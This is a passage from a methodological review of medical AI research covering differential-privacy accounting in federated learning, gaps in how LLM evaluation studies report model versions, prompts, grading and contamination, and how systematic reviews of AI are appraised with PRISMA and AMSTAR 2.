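Every use of the same records adds to the privacy loss, so ε has to cover every training step in every round. The simplest method adds up the ε of each step. Tighter methods, such as Rényi accounting, give a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A single round can therefore have an excellent ε even when the total is very poor.

Makhanov and colleagues' paper gives incompatible values of ε. The abstract gives a value below 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the methods section gives about 2.42 for a single step. Each simulated hospital took about 12,500 steps (100 rounds of five epochs, with about 25 batches per epoch). Adding up ε over those steps gives about 30,250, and the square-root rule gives about 270.

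The figure of 270 may itself be too high. The researchers' formula assumes that one image can shift a training step by the full clipping limit. But they describe adding the noise after averaging a batch of 32 images, and one image can shift that average by only 1/32 of the limit. A reader would need the code to check whether the program did this. If it did, the 270 should be about 8, and tighter accounting might bring it below 1 after all.

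*HIV-PrivFed* did its privacy accounting separately for each city. An average city had about 110 training patients, so with batches of 32, each patient had about a one-in-four chance of being in any given step. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, the chance would be about 1 in 300. Each patient would contribute just as often over the whole training, but it would be much harder to tell from the result whether a particular patient took part.

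The smallest site therefore tends to have the weakest guarantee, and the guarantee that covers every patient in the federation is no stronger than that site's ε. In *HIV-PrivFed*, the worst city's ε ranged from 22.1 to 224.1 across the settings tested, far above the nominal targets. Since exp(22) is more than 3 billion, the researchers conclude that these budgets give no meaningful guarantee. They also calculated that, at one noise setting, raising the average number of patients per city from about 110 to about 181 would lower the worst ε only from 92.9 to 76.6.

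Privacy loss also adds up over repeated training runs. In *MediNet* (2026), a platform for federated training, each site sets a total ε for each dataset. The software deducts what each job uses and refuses any job that would exceed the total. Most papers describe one final run, but if the team tuned its settings on the same patients, those runs also count toward the total ε.

### What the noise costs

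The first four rows below come from studies that Mohammadi and colleagues collected. The last is from *Fed-XLM-R* (2026), a federated model that classifies mental-health text for triage.

| Data | Measure | Without differential privacy | Higher ε | Lower ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) |
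| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |
| Mental-health text | Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.0% (ε = 10) | 88.3% (ε = 1) |

The losses are often small at an ε near 8 or 10 and much larger near 1, but they depend heavily on the data. The speech model made about 12 times as many errors at ε = 0.9 as without noise. Mohammadi and colleagues list ε for these results but not δ, so even models with similar ε may not offer the same protection.

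Small datasets lose the most performance because the noise has to hide each patient among fewer others. In *HIV-PrivFed*, AUROC was between 0.629 and 0.650 at very loose privacy budgets, but fell to 0.553 at ε = 8 and 0.524 at ε = 4, barely better than chance. The model was usable only at the loose budgets, which gave patients no meaningful formal protection.

A reviewer should also check that a private model has learned something. At Makhanov and colleagues' main noise setting, one model told normal from abnormal images with 83.6% accuracy and an F1 of 0.78. It may have done little more than guess the more common class. If 84% of the test images were abnormal, calling every image abnormal would give 84% accuracy and an F1 of 0.77, averaged over both classes and weighted by class size. The paper's description implies that two thirds of the test images were abnormal, but in that case a model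 with 83.6% accuracy would have an F1 above 0.78, averaged the same way.

Noise can also affect some patients more than others. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness under differential privacy. In the speech study, the noise affected some age groups disproportionately. Overall accuracy could hide this difference, so a paper should report results for each group with and without the noise.

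### What the reviews found

Reviewers have counted privacy methods in federated studies, with very different results:

| Review | Studies | Differential privacy | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, cancer imaging | 68 | 7 (10%) | 6 (9%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, new methods for healthcare | 89 | 6 (7%) | 13 (15%) |
| *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* | 38 | 24 (63%) | 12 (32%) |

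The ethics review included only studies that discussed ethical issues such as privacy, so it found more protection. Zhang and colleagues excluded papers with "attack" or "blockchain" in the title or abstract, which probably removed some of the work most concerned with security. None of the three percentages is a good estimate for federated medical research as a whole.

In the cancer review, 36 of the 68 studies relied only on keeping data local. Another 16 shared just part of the model or some intermediate results, which reduces what leaves a hospital but doesn't necessarily give a formal privacy guarantee.

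In the review by Zhang and colleagues, 70 of the 89 studies exchanged unencrypted data. Of the other 19, 13 used homomorphic encryption, one used a conventional shared key, three discussed encrypting the channel, and two reported encrypting the data but did not name a method.

However, "unencrypted" can mean that a team chose not to encrypt or that it didn't mention encryption. Zhang and colleagues don't explain in their main text how they counted papers that didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues have no category for "not described", so the 36 could include a study that used an encrypted connection but didn't report it.

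Many of these experiments were also simulations. If all the "hospitals" are programs on one computer, there is no network connection to encrypt. The fair criticism is then that the authors didn't explain what a real network would need. Reviewers could keep these cases apart by recording them differently:

| What the authors write | What to record |
|---|---|
| "We used no protection beyond keeping data local" | No further protection |
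| Nothing about encryption, aggregation or noise | Not described |
| "We encrypted all updates" | Claimed, but method not described |
| A named method with its settings | Described |
| All sites ran on one computer | Simulated; record any protection proposed for real use |

Reporting on differential privacy has similar gaps. Mohammadi and colleagues tabulate 29 studies that used DP-SGD. They found no accounting method for eight of them. Five of those eight were among the nine federated studies, and three were among the 20 that trained on pooled data. The numbers are small, but the omission was more common in the federated studies, where accounting is harder because every site has its own ε.

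A description such as "strong privacy" is not enough to judge a claim, because papers use it for different levels of protection. Mohammadi and colleagues call an ε of 5 to 10 strong protection, while *MediNet* reserves "strong" for values below 1. *FedMamba-IoMT*, a study of software that detects intrusions into networks of medical devices, notes that healthcare has no agreed standard for an acceptable ε. With each ε, it reports the noise level and the fraction of the data sampled at each step, so that readers can recalculate the value.

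### Rewriting a vague claim

Many papers contain a sentence like "Patient privacy was preserved by federated learning," and reviewers sometimes repeat the idea. *Multi-Task and Federated Learning for Breast and Lung Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, a 2026 survey, has a table column for privacy mechanisms that lists "Implicitly via federated architecture" for several lung-cancer studies.

The sentence doesn't identify what left the hospitals, who received it or what protected it. "Preserved" also implies that no patient information could escape, which federated learning alone can't guarantee. A version that a reviewer could assess might look like this, for an invented study:

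> Six hospitals kept all patient records on their own computers. In each of 40 rounds, every hospital sent its model weights and number of training patients to a server at one university, over a connection encrypted with TLS. Secure aggregation gave the server only the sum of the six sets of weights. Each hospital trained for one epoch per round with DP-SGD (batch size 50, noise multiplier 1.0, clipping norm 1.0). By Rényi accounting, ε over all 40 rounds was at most 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the smallest hospital, which had 5,000 patients. Each patient contributed one photograph, so this limit applies per patient. It doesn't cover the runs we used to choose the learning rate. Only the six hospitals will receive the model.

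A reviewer may still think an ε of 5 is too high, or object to the tuning runs, but now has the information to judge both. From the batch size and the number of patients, the reviewer can work out that each step used about 1% of the smallest hospital's patients. That rate, the 4,000 steps and the noise multiplier are enough to recalculate ε.

A team that used none of these methods can be just as clear:

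> Records stayed at the hospitals, which sent model weights to the server over an encrypted connection. We did not use secure aggregation or differential privacy. The server's operator and anyone who receives the model might therefore be able to learn something about patients in the training data. A contract forbids the operator from trying to do so.

This is a much weaker claim than "privacy was preserved", but the reviewer can record every item in it. Mohammadi and colleagues also recommend reporting performance with and without the privacy method, and at several values of ε, so that readers can see how much the protection reduces performance.

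### Can contracts and governance be enough?

Researchers can have good reasons not to use formal privacy guarantees. Adding noise can make a model miss diagnoses, which also harms patients, and homomorphic encryption requires 10 to 100 times as much computation, according to *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*. Hospitals already protect data in other ways. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* describes the "Five Safes", a framework common among British data holders that calls for trusted researchers, ethical projects, secure settings, data that protect against identification, and outputs that don't disclose private information. Differential privacy mainly protects the outputs, so readers can't tell from even a very low ε whether an unauthorized person can open the records.

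The defense is strongest when the model stays among a few known hospitals. If a university runs the server under a contract that limits access and requires logs, the hospitals may reasonably decide that the remaining risk doesn't justify a large loss of accuracy. The defense is much weaker if the team publishes the model, because a contract can't bind people who never signed it. The technical protection a reviewer expects should therefore depend on what the team plans to do with the finished model.

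A paper that relies on governance still needs to describe it. In the ethics review, only 16 of the 38 studies explicitly discussed governance. Seven of those mentioned a need for oversight bodies, and two addressed patient representation. Shi and colleagues suggest defining who controls network access, who can start training, who approves model updates, and who responds to a security problem. Authors could name those people or committees in a few sentences, along with any agreement that covers the server and the finished model.

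Researchers who use differential privacy also need to explain their choice of ε. According to the ethics review, most took it from earlier papers or chose it by testing how much accuracy they would lose, and gave little reason why it suited the clinical setting. An ε that is acceptable for a model of common eye disease may be too high for one trained on HIV records, because disclosure could do those patients much more harm.

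## What do medical studies of large language models leave out?

Most medical studies of large language models (LLMs) test models that the researchers have no copy of. An LLM is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. The best-known ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, run on the provider's computers. The provider can update or withdraw a model at any time, and usually keeps its training data secret. A hospital that receives a trained federated model, by contrast, has its own copy, which will behave the same way next year.

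"GPT-4o answered 80% of the questions correctly" is an incomplete result. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, point out that an interface labeled "gpt-4o" could be running any of three versions, dated May, August and November 2024, without notice to the user. The score also depends on the prompt (the text the researchers sent), the model's settings, and who decided which answers were right.

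### How often studies identify the model

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) counted what 246 radiology studies reported. The studies appeared between the end of November 2022 and December 2024.

| Detail | Studies (of 246) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 246 | 100% |
| Full prompts | 101 | 41.1% |
| Date of access | 88 | 35.8% |
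| Exact version | 68 | 27.6% |
| Whether the team used an API | 62 | 25.2% |
| Number of times the team asked each question | 56 | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 41 | 16.7% |

(An API is a connection through which a program, rather than a person at a chat window, sends the questions. The article's text puts the last row at 34 studies, or 13.8%.)

An access date can partly replace a missing version, because the model's name and the date narrow the possibilities to what the provider offered that day. But at least 90 of the 246 studies gave neither a version nor an access date.

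An earlier review, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), found that only one of 137 studies fully described the model's version, and 36 described none of the model's characteristics. The two reviews cover different fields and probably set different standards for a full description, so the gap between their results isn't good evidence that reporting improved.

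Researchers sometimes can't find out which model they are testing. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, an October 2026 study of advice on rectal prolapse, two of the five products (Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity) didn't disclose their underlying model. The researchers recorded the names and modes shown on the websites and didn't guess at the rest. They could probably have done little more with public websites, but readers still won't know which model gave the advice from those two products.

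Results also depend on the product around the model. According to Park and colleagues, a chat website may add hidden instructions or remember earlier sessions. Within one chat, each answer also depends on the questions before it, so they recommend an API for standalone questions. Some systems use retrieval, looking up documents and adding them to the prompt. If a study doesn't say whether the system used retrieval or web search, a reviewer can't tell whether an answer came from the model's training or from a document it was given. If the test case was published, the system may even have retrieved the case report.

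### How much the prompt can change the answer

In a radiology study that Park and colleagues cite, asking a model to "calculate" rather than "determine" a LI-RADS category (a standard grade for how likely a liver lesion is to be cancer) substantially changed its output. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answered the same multiple-choice question correctly under three styles of prompt and incorrectly under two, including one that told it to act as a physician taking a licensing exam.

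A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend on the order of the options. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) measures this with a flip rate, the share of questions on which a model changes its answer when the researchers reorder the options. A model that reliably chose the correct answers would have a flip rate near zero.

Removing the answer choices has the largest measured effect here. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with the choices and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 percentage points. Guessing accounts for only about 6 of the 31 points, since a model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 82.3%.

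The 50.9% is an imperfect measure too, because some exam questions make little sense without their options. Several answers would be defensible, but only one matches the key. The format also affects comparisons between models. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna were almost tied with the choices, at 89.6% and 89.8%. Without them, Qwen scored about 61% and GPT-5.6 Luna about 66%, as estimated from the recorded costs per correct answer. A review that recorded both formats as "accuracy on licensing questions" would be mixing two different tests.

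A reviewer needs the exact prompt to know which test a team ran, but 26.0% of the radiology studies gave no prompt and another 32.9% gave only examples. The share of studies that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% of those published before July 25, 2024 to 30.3% of later ones. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a July 2026 review, covered eight studies, and none reported its prompts in full.

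How a team chose its prompt matters as much as the prompt's wording. If the researchers tried 20 prompts on the test questions and published the best result, the score is too high. The same bias arises when a team picks its decision threshold on test data. Park and colleagues add that someone who has merely seen the test questions may write prompts that suit those questions.

### Temperature and repeated runs

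An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature controls how random the choice is. In the standard method, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model completing "The most likely diagnosis is" gives pneumonia 60%, COVID-19 30% and pneumothorax 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word, pneumonia.

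Two people can therefore ask the same question and get different answers. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a May 2026 review of models that suggest cancer treatments, cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when the researchers repeated the question. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't show that one model is more consistent than the other. Only 3 of the review's 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature.

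If a team repeats its questions, it also has to say how it combined the answers. Take a question that a model gets right 40% of the time, and ask it five times:

| Rule for scoring five answers | Chance of scoring the question as correct |
|---|---|
| Use the first answer | 40% |
| Take the majority | 32% |
| Accept any correct answer | 92% |

The last rule is lenient, because a doctor who asked the same question five times and got different answers wouldn't know which one to believe. Of the 51 radiology studies that repeated their questions, 42 explained how they combined the results and 28 analyzed how well the answers agreed.

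The temperature setting may matter less than its place on the checklists suggests. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites a test in which GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 98.7% and 99.0% at every temperature from 0 to 1.5. That task was easy for the model, though, and chance can affect results more on harder questions. Still, if a paper gives its prompts and the results of several runs, a missing temperature is a minor gap. Reporting the temperature doesn't make up for leaving out the prompts and repeated runs, because even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers.

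### Who graded the answers

A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but someone has to judge free text. In 64.5% of the studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed, the standard for a good answer was subjective. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a 2026 review, found no blinding in 24 of 31 studies, so the graders could have known which answers came from a machine. In *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots' Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions*, each pair of graders included the information scientist who had written the human answer. The researchers wanted to use that person's knowledge of the topic, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

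Many teams now have a second LLM do the grading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Chen, 2026) reviewed such studies and found that AI graders often agree moderately to strongly with experts, but that reliability varies substantially by task. Each study therefore needs to test its AI grader, and the paper should name the grader's version and print its instructions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's checks are a good example to follow. They used one grader, Claude Sonnet 5, with fixed instructions. To test how well it judged whether two questions matched, they gave it pairs with known answers. It accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 mismatches. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts. That sample is small, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 90%, but an error of that size couldn't explain a 31-point drop.

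### Whether the model had already seen the questions

Popular medical exam questions are public, and providers train their models on text from the internet. If the test questions were in that text, the model may have memorized the answers. Researchers call this contamination, a form of data leakage that the people running the test usually can't rule out.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that models had already seen the test questions by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to write the question. Two of the strongest models reconstructed 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct.

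Even if memory explained all 7.4 points and applied to a quarter of the questions, it would add only about 2 points to a model's overall score. The true effect could be smaller, because easy questions are probably also easier to reconstruct. But a model might remember an answer without being able to write out the question, and this method would miss that.

Other researchers compare scores on cases published before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end:

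- In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on cases published after its cutoff.
- In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases after their cutoff, by at most about 4 points. The comparison was with the full set, which includes the newer cases, so the gap between old and new is somewhat larger.
- *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found limited signs of contamination in exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026, and not enough to explain why scores dropped when the researchers altered the questions.

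Newer cases may also be harder, or depend on medical knowledge that didn't exist when the model was trained, so the gap between old and new cases is at best an upper estimate of contamination. These estimates are mostly a few points, which doesn't make exam scores meaningless but is enough to reverse the ranking of models that are 2 points apart. A reviewer can usually check when the questions went online, and should write "possible contamination" if that was before the model's training cutoff.

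### Exams, invented cases and real patients

Uncontaminated exam questions still aren't patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies published from January 2022 to September 2025:

| What the study used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
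| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the studies with real data were prospective randomized trials. An LLM helped with the review, so individual studies may be misclassified, but the totals agree fairly well with smaller reviews. The infectious-disease review found real patient data in 32% of its studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 review, found it in 24.1% of 187 studies, and another 25.7% didn't give enough detail to tell. The share in radiology is higher, at 41.5%, perhaps because hospitals have large archives of written reports that suit an LLM.

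At least a quarter of the 4,609 studies had a sample of fewer than 30. If a model gets 20 of 30 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 49% to 81%, too wide a range for detecting most of the effects described above.

### How a review's numbers age

Huo and colleagues ran their search in October 2023 and published in February 2025. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* was published in October 2026, based on a search from June 2025. The studies in a review are older still, since each went through peer review first. In the radiology review, 153 of the 246 studies tested GPT-4 and 85 tested GPT-3.5. Takita and colleagues' pooled accuracy is dated for the same reason.

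Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models in September 2026 on three question sets for which scores from 2023 exist:

| Question set | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best model in September 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam | 86.1% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 73.7% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 81.2% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

A 2023 review could have correctly concluded that GPT-4 scored slightly below experts on the licensing exam, but that conclusion would be wrong today. Its conclusion about research abstracts would still hold. Because the three scores have changed by such different amounts, a reader can't correct an old pooled figure by adding a few points to it. Some of the gain on the exams may also come from contamination, since the questions have been online the whole time.

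### What a reviewer can do about it

The simplest step is to group results by model version instead of pooling everything called "ChatGPT", but this would leave out almost three quarters of radiology papers, which don't identify the version. Grouping by family ("GPT-4") keeps more studies but mixes versions. With either grouping, a difference between groups may come from the questions, because the teams that tested the newer model probably set different ones. Comparing models within one study avoids this, and 116 of the 246 radiology studies tested more than one model.

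Another option is a living review, which the reviewers update on a schedule. The workload is heavy. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 3.2 new papers appear each day, or nearly 300 every three months, which is why they used an LLM to help. Even an up-to-date review will describe last year's models if this month's papers tested those models.

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, a September 2026 review, reports the direction of effects but not their size, partly because the studies were too different to pool. It also warns that conclusions about specific models may not last. Findings about direction will probably hold longer than percentages, although a technique that helped a weak model may not help a strong one.

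A reviewer can also rerun a published test on a current model. This can be cheap. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to put 3,076 multiple-choice questions to twelve models. They logged the exact model identifier and the time of every request, so readers know which version produced each score. But a rerun needs the original questions and full prompts, and free-text answers also need a grader. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, the rerun gives a new result but can't check the old one. The longer the questions have been public, the more likely the new model was trained on them.

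Rerunning a test on hospital records is harder, because the hospital may not be allowed to send them to a provider. The hospital could instead test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It can keep that exact version for as long as it likes, so the model's score won't go out of date in the same way. The drawback is lower accuracy. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, the smaller models, which a hospital could most easily run, scored 8.7 points lower on average than larger models from the same companies.

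## How reliable are the reviews themselves?

Reviewers can check a study by rebuilding a two-by-two table or rerunning a published test, but few readers check the review in the same way. Most rely on the methods section's statement that the team followed PRISMA, which is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

### What PRISMA 2020 asks for

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version of PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), a checklist of 27 items. Reviewers should give the full search strategy for every database and state how many people screened each record. They should also report how they assessed risk of bias, including the tool and the number of assessors (item 11), and give the assessment of each study (item 18). Other items cover the protocol (the plan a team writes before it starts),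 competing interests, and whether the extracted data are public.

These PRISMA items require only disclosure, so a team that never registered a protocol can satisfy the registration item by saying so. Page and colleagues write that PRISMA is not a guide to conducting a review and that nobody should use it to judge how well a review was conducted.

Many reviewers say they use PRISMA 2020 as a guide to doing a review, although it is a guideline for reporting one. Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews*, took a random sample of 200 reviews on any subject that cite PRISMA 2020 and checked how each team described using it. In 55.5% the team described a use outside its scope, typically as a guide to doing the review. Only 20.5% clearly described using it for reporting, and the wording in the rest was ambiguous. Loose wording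 doesn't prove poor work, since a team may have consulted a proper handbook without mentioning it. But PRISMA doesn't explain how to assess risk of bias, so a team that relied on it alone would have had no instructions for that step.

In the eye-disease review, for example, Gulati and colleagues write that they followed PRISMA to ensure "transparency, correctness, and reproducibility". They list seven steps, from defining the questions to publishing the findings, but none of them is an appraisal of the studies. They knew appraisal tools existed, because their summary of an earlier review by Crowson and colleagues mentions its use of PROBAST.

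### What AMSTAR 2 appraises

AMSTAR 2 is a tool for judging how well a team conducted its review. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, wrote 16 questions and marked seven as critical:

- Did the team register a protocol before it started?
- Was the literature search adequate?
- Did the team justify excluding individual studies?
- Did it assess the risk of bias in the included studies properly?
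- If it pooled results, were the methods appropriate?
- Did it consider risk of bias when interpreting the results?
- Did it look for publication bias, the tendency of flattering results to reach print more often?

One critical flaw lowers confidence in the review to "low", and two or more lower it to "critically low", however good the other answers are. Shea and colleagues advise against adding up the answers, because a good total can hide a serious flaw. If a review gives no information on a question, the answer is "No". This is stricter than PROBAST+AI, where an assessor can answer "no information".

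AMSTAR 2's developers made it for reviews of treatments and did not try to cover the special requirements of reviews of diagnostic tests, which include most reviews of medical AI. For that reason, *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification*, an umbrella review (a review of reviews), instead used a checklist from JBI, an Australian organization for evidence-based healthcare. Another tool, ROBIS, covers reviews of diagnosis and prognosis as well as treatment, so it is probably the better choice for AI, though many assessors use AMSTAR 2 anyway.

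### How often reviews of AI appraise their studies

Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, made the broadest count of how many reviews appraise their primary studies, though it is now old. They searched for reviews of diagnostic AI published from 2000 to December 2020. They report 50 reviews in the abstract but 48 in the text, and their tables support the smaller number. Of these, 36 (75%) appraised their primary studies and 27 (56%) used QUADAS-2.

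| What the AI examined | Reviews | Appraised their studies | Used QUADAS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, MRI and similar scans | 23 | 14 | 7 |
| X-rays and ultrasound | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Photographs and endoscopy | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Tissue slides | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Electrocardiograms | 2 | 2 | 2 |

(Three reviews appear in more than one row.)

Two of the reviews of brain scans used an unsuitable appraisal tool, the Jadad score, which was designed for randomized trials. Teams that used QUADAS-2 rated 57.5% of the primary studies at high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection. The teams behind the 12 reviews without any appraisal would probably have found similar problems if they had done one.

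Later evidence comes mostly from umbrella reviews of single diseases. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in oral squamous cell carcinoma detection* covers 15 reviews of AI for mouth cancer and reports that 12 of them (80%) used a standardized appraisal tool, which was QUADAS-2 in nine cases. One of the 12 actually wrote a narrative appraisal, so the correct count is 11. With so few reviews, the 80% doesn't show progress since 2020. The article also gives the reviews an average AMSTAR 2 score of 9.1 out of 16, although Shea and colleagues advise against such totals. Some columns in its table don't match AMSTAR 2 either. For example, "Status of Publication" had its own question in the original AMSTAR but not in AMSTAR 2.

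*Artificial intelligence support for diagnosis of neurodevelopmental disorders during childhood* has much harsher ratings. Under AMSTAR 2, 80% of its reviews were rated critically low, 14% low, 1% moderate and 5% high. A review can be rated critically low because the team didn't register a protocol and didn't list the studies it excluded. These omissions make a review harder to trust, but they don't make its results wrong.

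Reviews often lack a protocol. In *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Caries Diagnosis and Detection*, an umbrella review on tooth decay, six of the included reviews followed PRISMA or its version for diagnostic tests, but only three reported a protocol in PROSPERO, the main public register. Without a protocol, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers chose their outcomes or exclusions after seeing the results.

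### Do the ratings change anything?

Reviewers can rate every study and then ignore the ratings when they draw conclusions. Jayakumar and colleagues counted how often reviewers appraised the included studies but not how often the ratings affected a conclusion, which is harder to determine from published reviews.

*Bridging the gap* (Yankam, 2026), a narrative review of methods, describes a good example. An earlier review covered 71 studies with 282 comparisons between machine learning and logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In the comparisons at low risk of bias, the difference in AUROC was 0.00. The reviewers could find this only because they rated each comparison's risk of bias and analyzed the low-risk ones separately.

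*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* took a weaker approach. It applied PROBAST+AI to the 15 studies in its meta-analysis, out of 213 in the review, and kept those at high risk of bias. It then examined them with a leave-one-out analysis, which repeats the pooling with a different study left out each time. This detects a single odd study but can miss a bias that several studies share. Suppose ten of 15 equally weighted studies are biased and report an AUROC of 0.95, while the other five are sound and report 0.85. The average is 0.917. Dropping any one biased study lowers it only to 0.914, but dropping all ten lowers it to 0.85.

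### One conclusion traced back to its evidence

*Federated Learning for Histopathology Image Classification* (Touhami, Fauzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies of models that classify tissue images. It states that federated learning "often matches or surpasses centralized performance while preserving privacy". To check the claim about performance, a reader needs both the federated and the centralized results from each study.

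The main results table has 21 rows, and only one of them includes a centralized result. The rest of the evidence is verbal:

| Federated method | Compared with centralized training, according to the review | Centralized result in the table |
|---|---|---|
| FedDropoutAvg | Approaches it | None |
| FedDBL | Better in certain settings | None |
| A federated consensus model | Better | None |
| SiloBN | Matches it | None |
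| FedImp, FedSAF, FedWSIDD | Close to it | None |
| UniFed | "Slightly lower accuracy" | 77.10%, against 69.37% for UniFed |

The table has only one pair of numbers that a reader can compare, and it goes against the conclusion. UniFed trailed by 7.7 points, which means a third more errors, so "slightly" understates the gap. FedAvg, which 14 of the 24 studies used, reached only 38.44% in the same experiment. The experiment was hard because the data differed greatly between sites, so it doesn't show that federated learning usually does this badly.

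The test data also need checking. Six studies used BreakHis, a public set of 7,909 breast-tissue images from only 82 patients, so it matters whether each team split the data by patient or by image. The review doesn't record this for any of them. Two other studies used LC25000, the set of flipped and rotated copies, which the review's discussion presents as a multi-center dataset that supports robustness. Another two used HAM10000, which the review describes as dermoscopic images. Those are magnified photographs of the skin surface, and the review's criteria exclude cancer studies that used images other than tissue slides.

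Most of the metrics are accuracy, but some are balanced accuracy, AUROC or F1. Some figures look miscopied. The abstract gives an accuracy range of 69.37% to 99.72%, but the table includes 67.1% and 100%. Two sets of studies share the figures 99.87% and 99.72%, but the second figure is labeled "combined" in one row and "colon" in the other. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

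Touhami and colleagues say they found no existing tool suitable for assessing risk of bias in medical AI, although PROBAST+AI had come out in 2025 and Crowson and colleagues had applied the older PROBAST to federated studies in 2022. Touhami's team instead answered 12 questions about each study and scored the answers 1, 0 or −1. Most of the questions concern reporting, such as whether the aim is clear, and none covers data leakage or external validation. One is whether the research contributes meaningfully to the literature, and every study got full marks for it. The scores range from 3 to 10, but the discussion only mentions where to find them, and the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

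Under AMSTAR 2, the lack of a protocol and of a proper risk-of-bias assessment would be two critical flaws, enough for a rating of "critically low". The review team acknowledges that it had no protocol, and it warns that the choice of model often explains gains better than federation does. The evidence shows only that several teams reported results close to those of centralized training, mostly on public images, which is a narrower claim than the review's headline. The review rarely gives the margins, and an extra column for the centralized results would have let readers judge the claim.

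A review's exclusions can also shape its findings. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* has a PROSPERO registration, which is better practice. Its team read 268 papers in full and kept 38. They rejected 87 for insufficient methodological detail and 74 for lack of clinical validation, although neither reason is among the review's stated exclusion criteria. These rejections may partly explain why the review lists clear descriptions of the federated design among the studies' common strengths.

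Ardila and colleagues' review of dental imaging is one of the better ones. They registered the protocol in advance and chose QUADAS-2 or PROBAST according to what each study did. They did not pool the results because the tasks and metrics were too different.

### Language models as review assistants

Several reviews of AI now use a language model to screen papers, extract data or draft risk-of-bias judgments. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, published a joint policy on this with three similar organizations. The policy, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), allows authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigor. People must oversee the AI, and the authors remain responsible for the result. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgment,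 including its name, version, date of use, limitations and the evidence that it works. They generally don't have to report AI used only for spelling and grammar.

In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Cochrane's Rapid Reviews Methods Group tells authors not to fully automate a rapid review or any single step of one. It accepts and even encourages AI that improves a review's quality.

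Screening is the step where using a model is easiest to justify. Flemyng and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a single person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies. A rapid review often has only one screener, so a model could serve as the second. If the model missed 10% and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, the two together would miss only 1.3%. If both tended to miss studies with badly written abstracts, they could still miss as much as 10% together.

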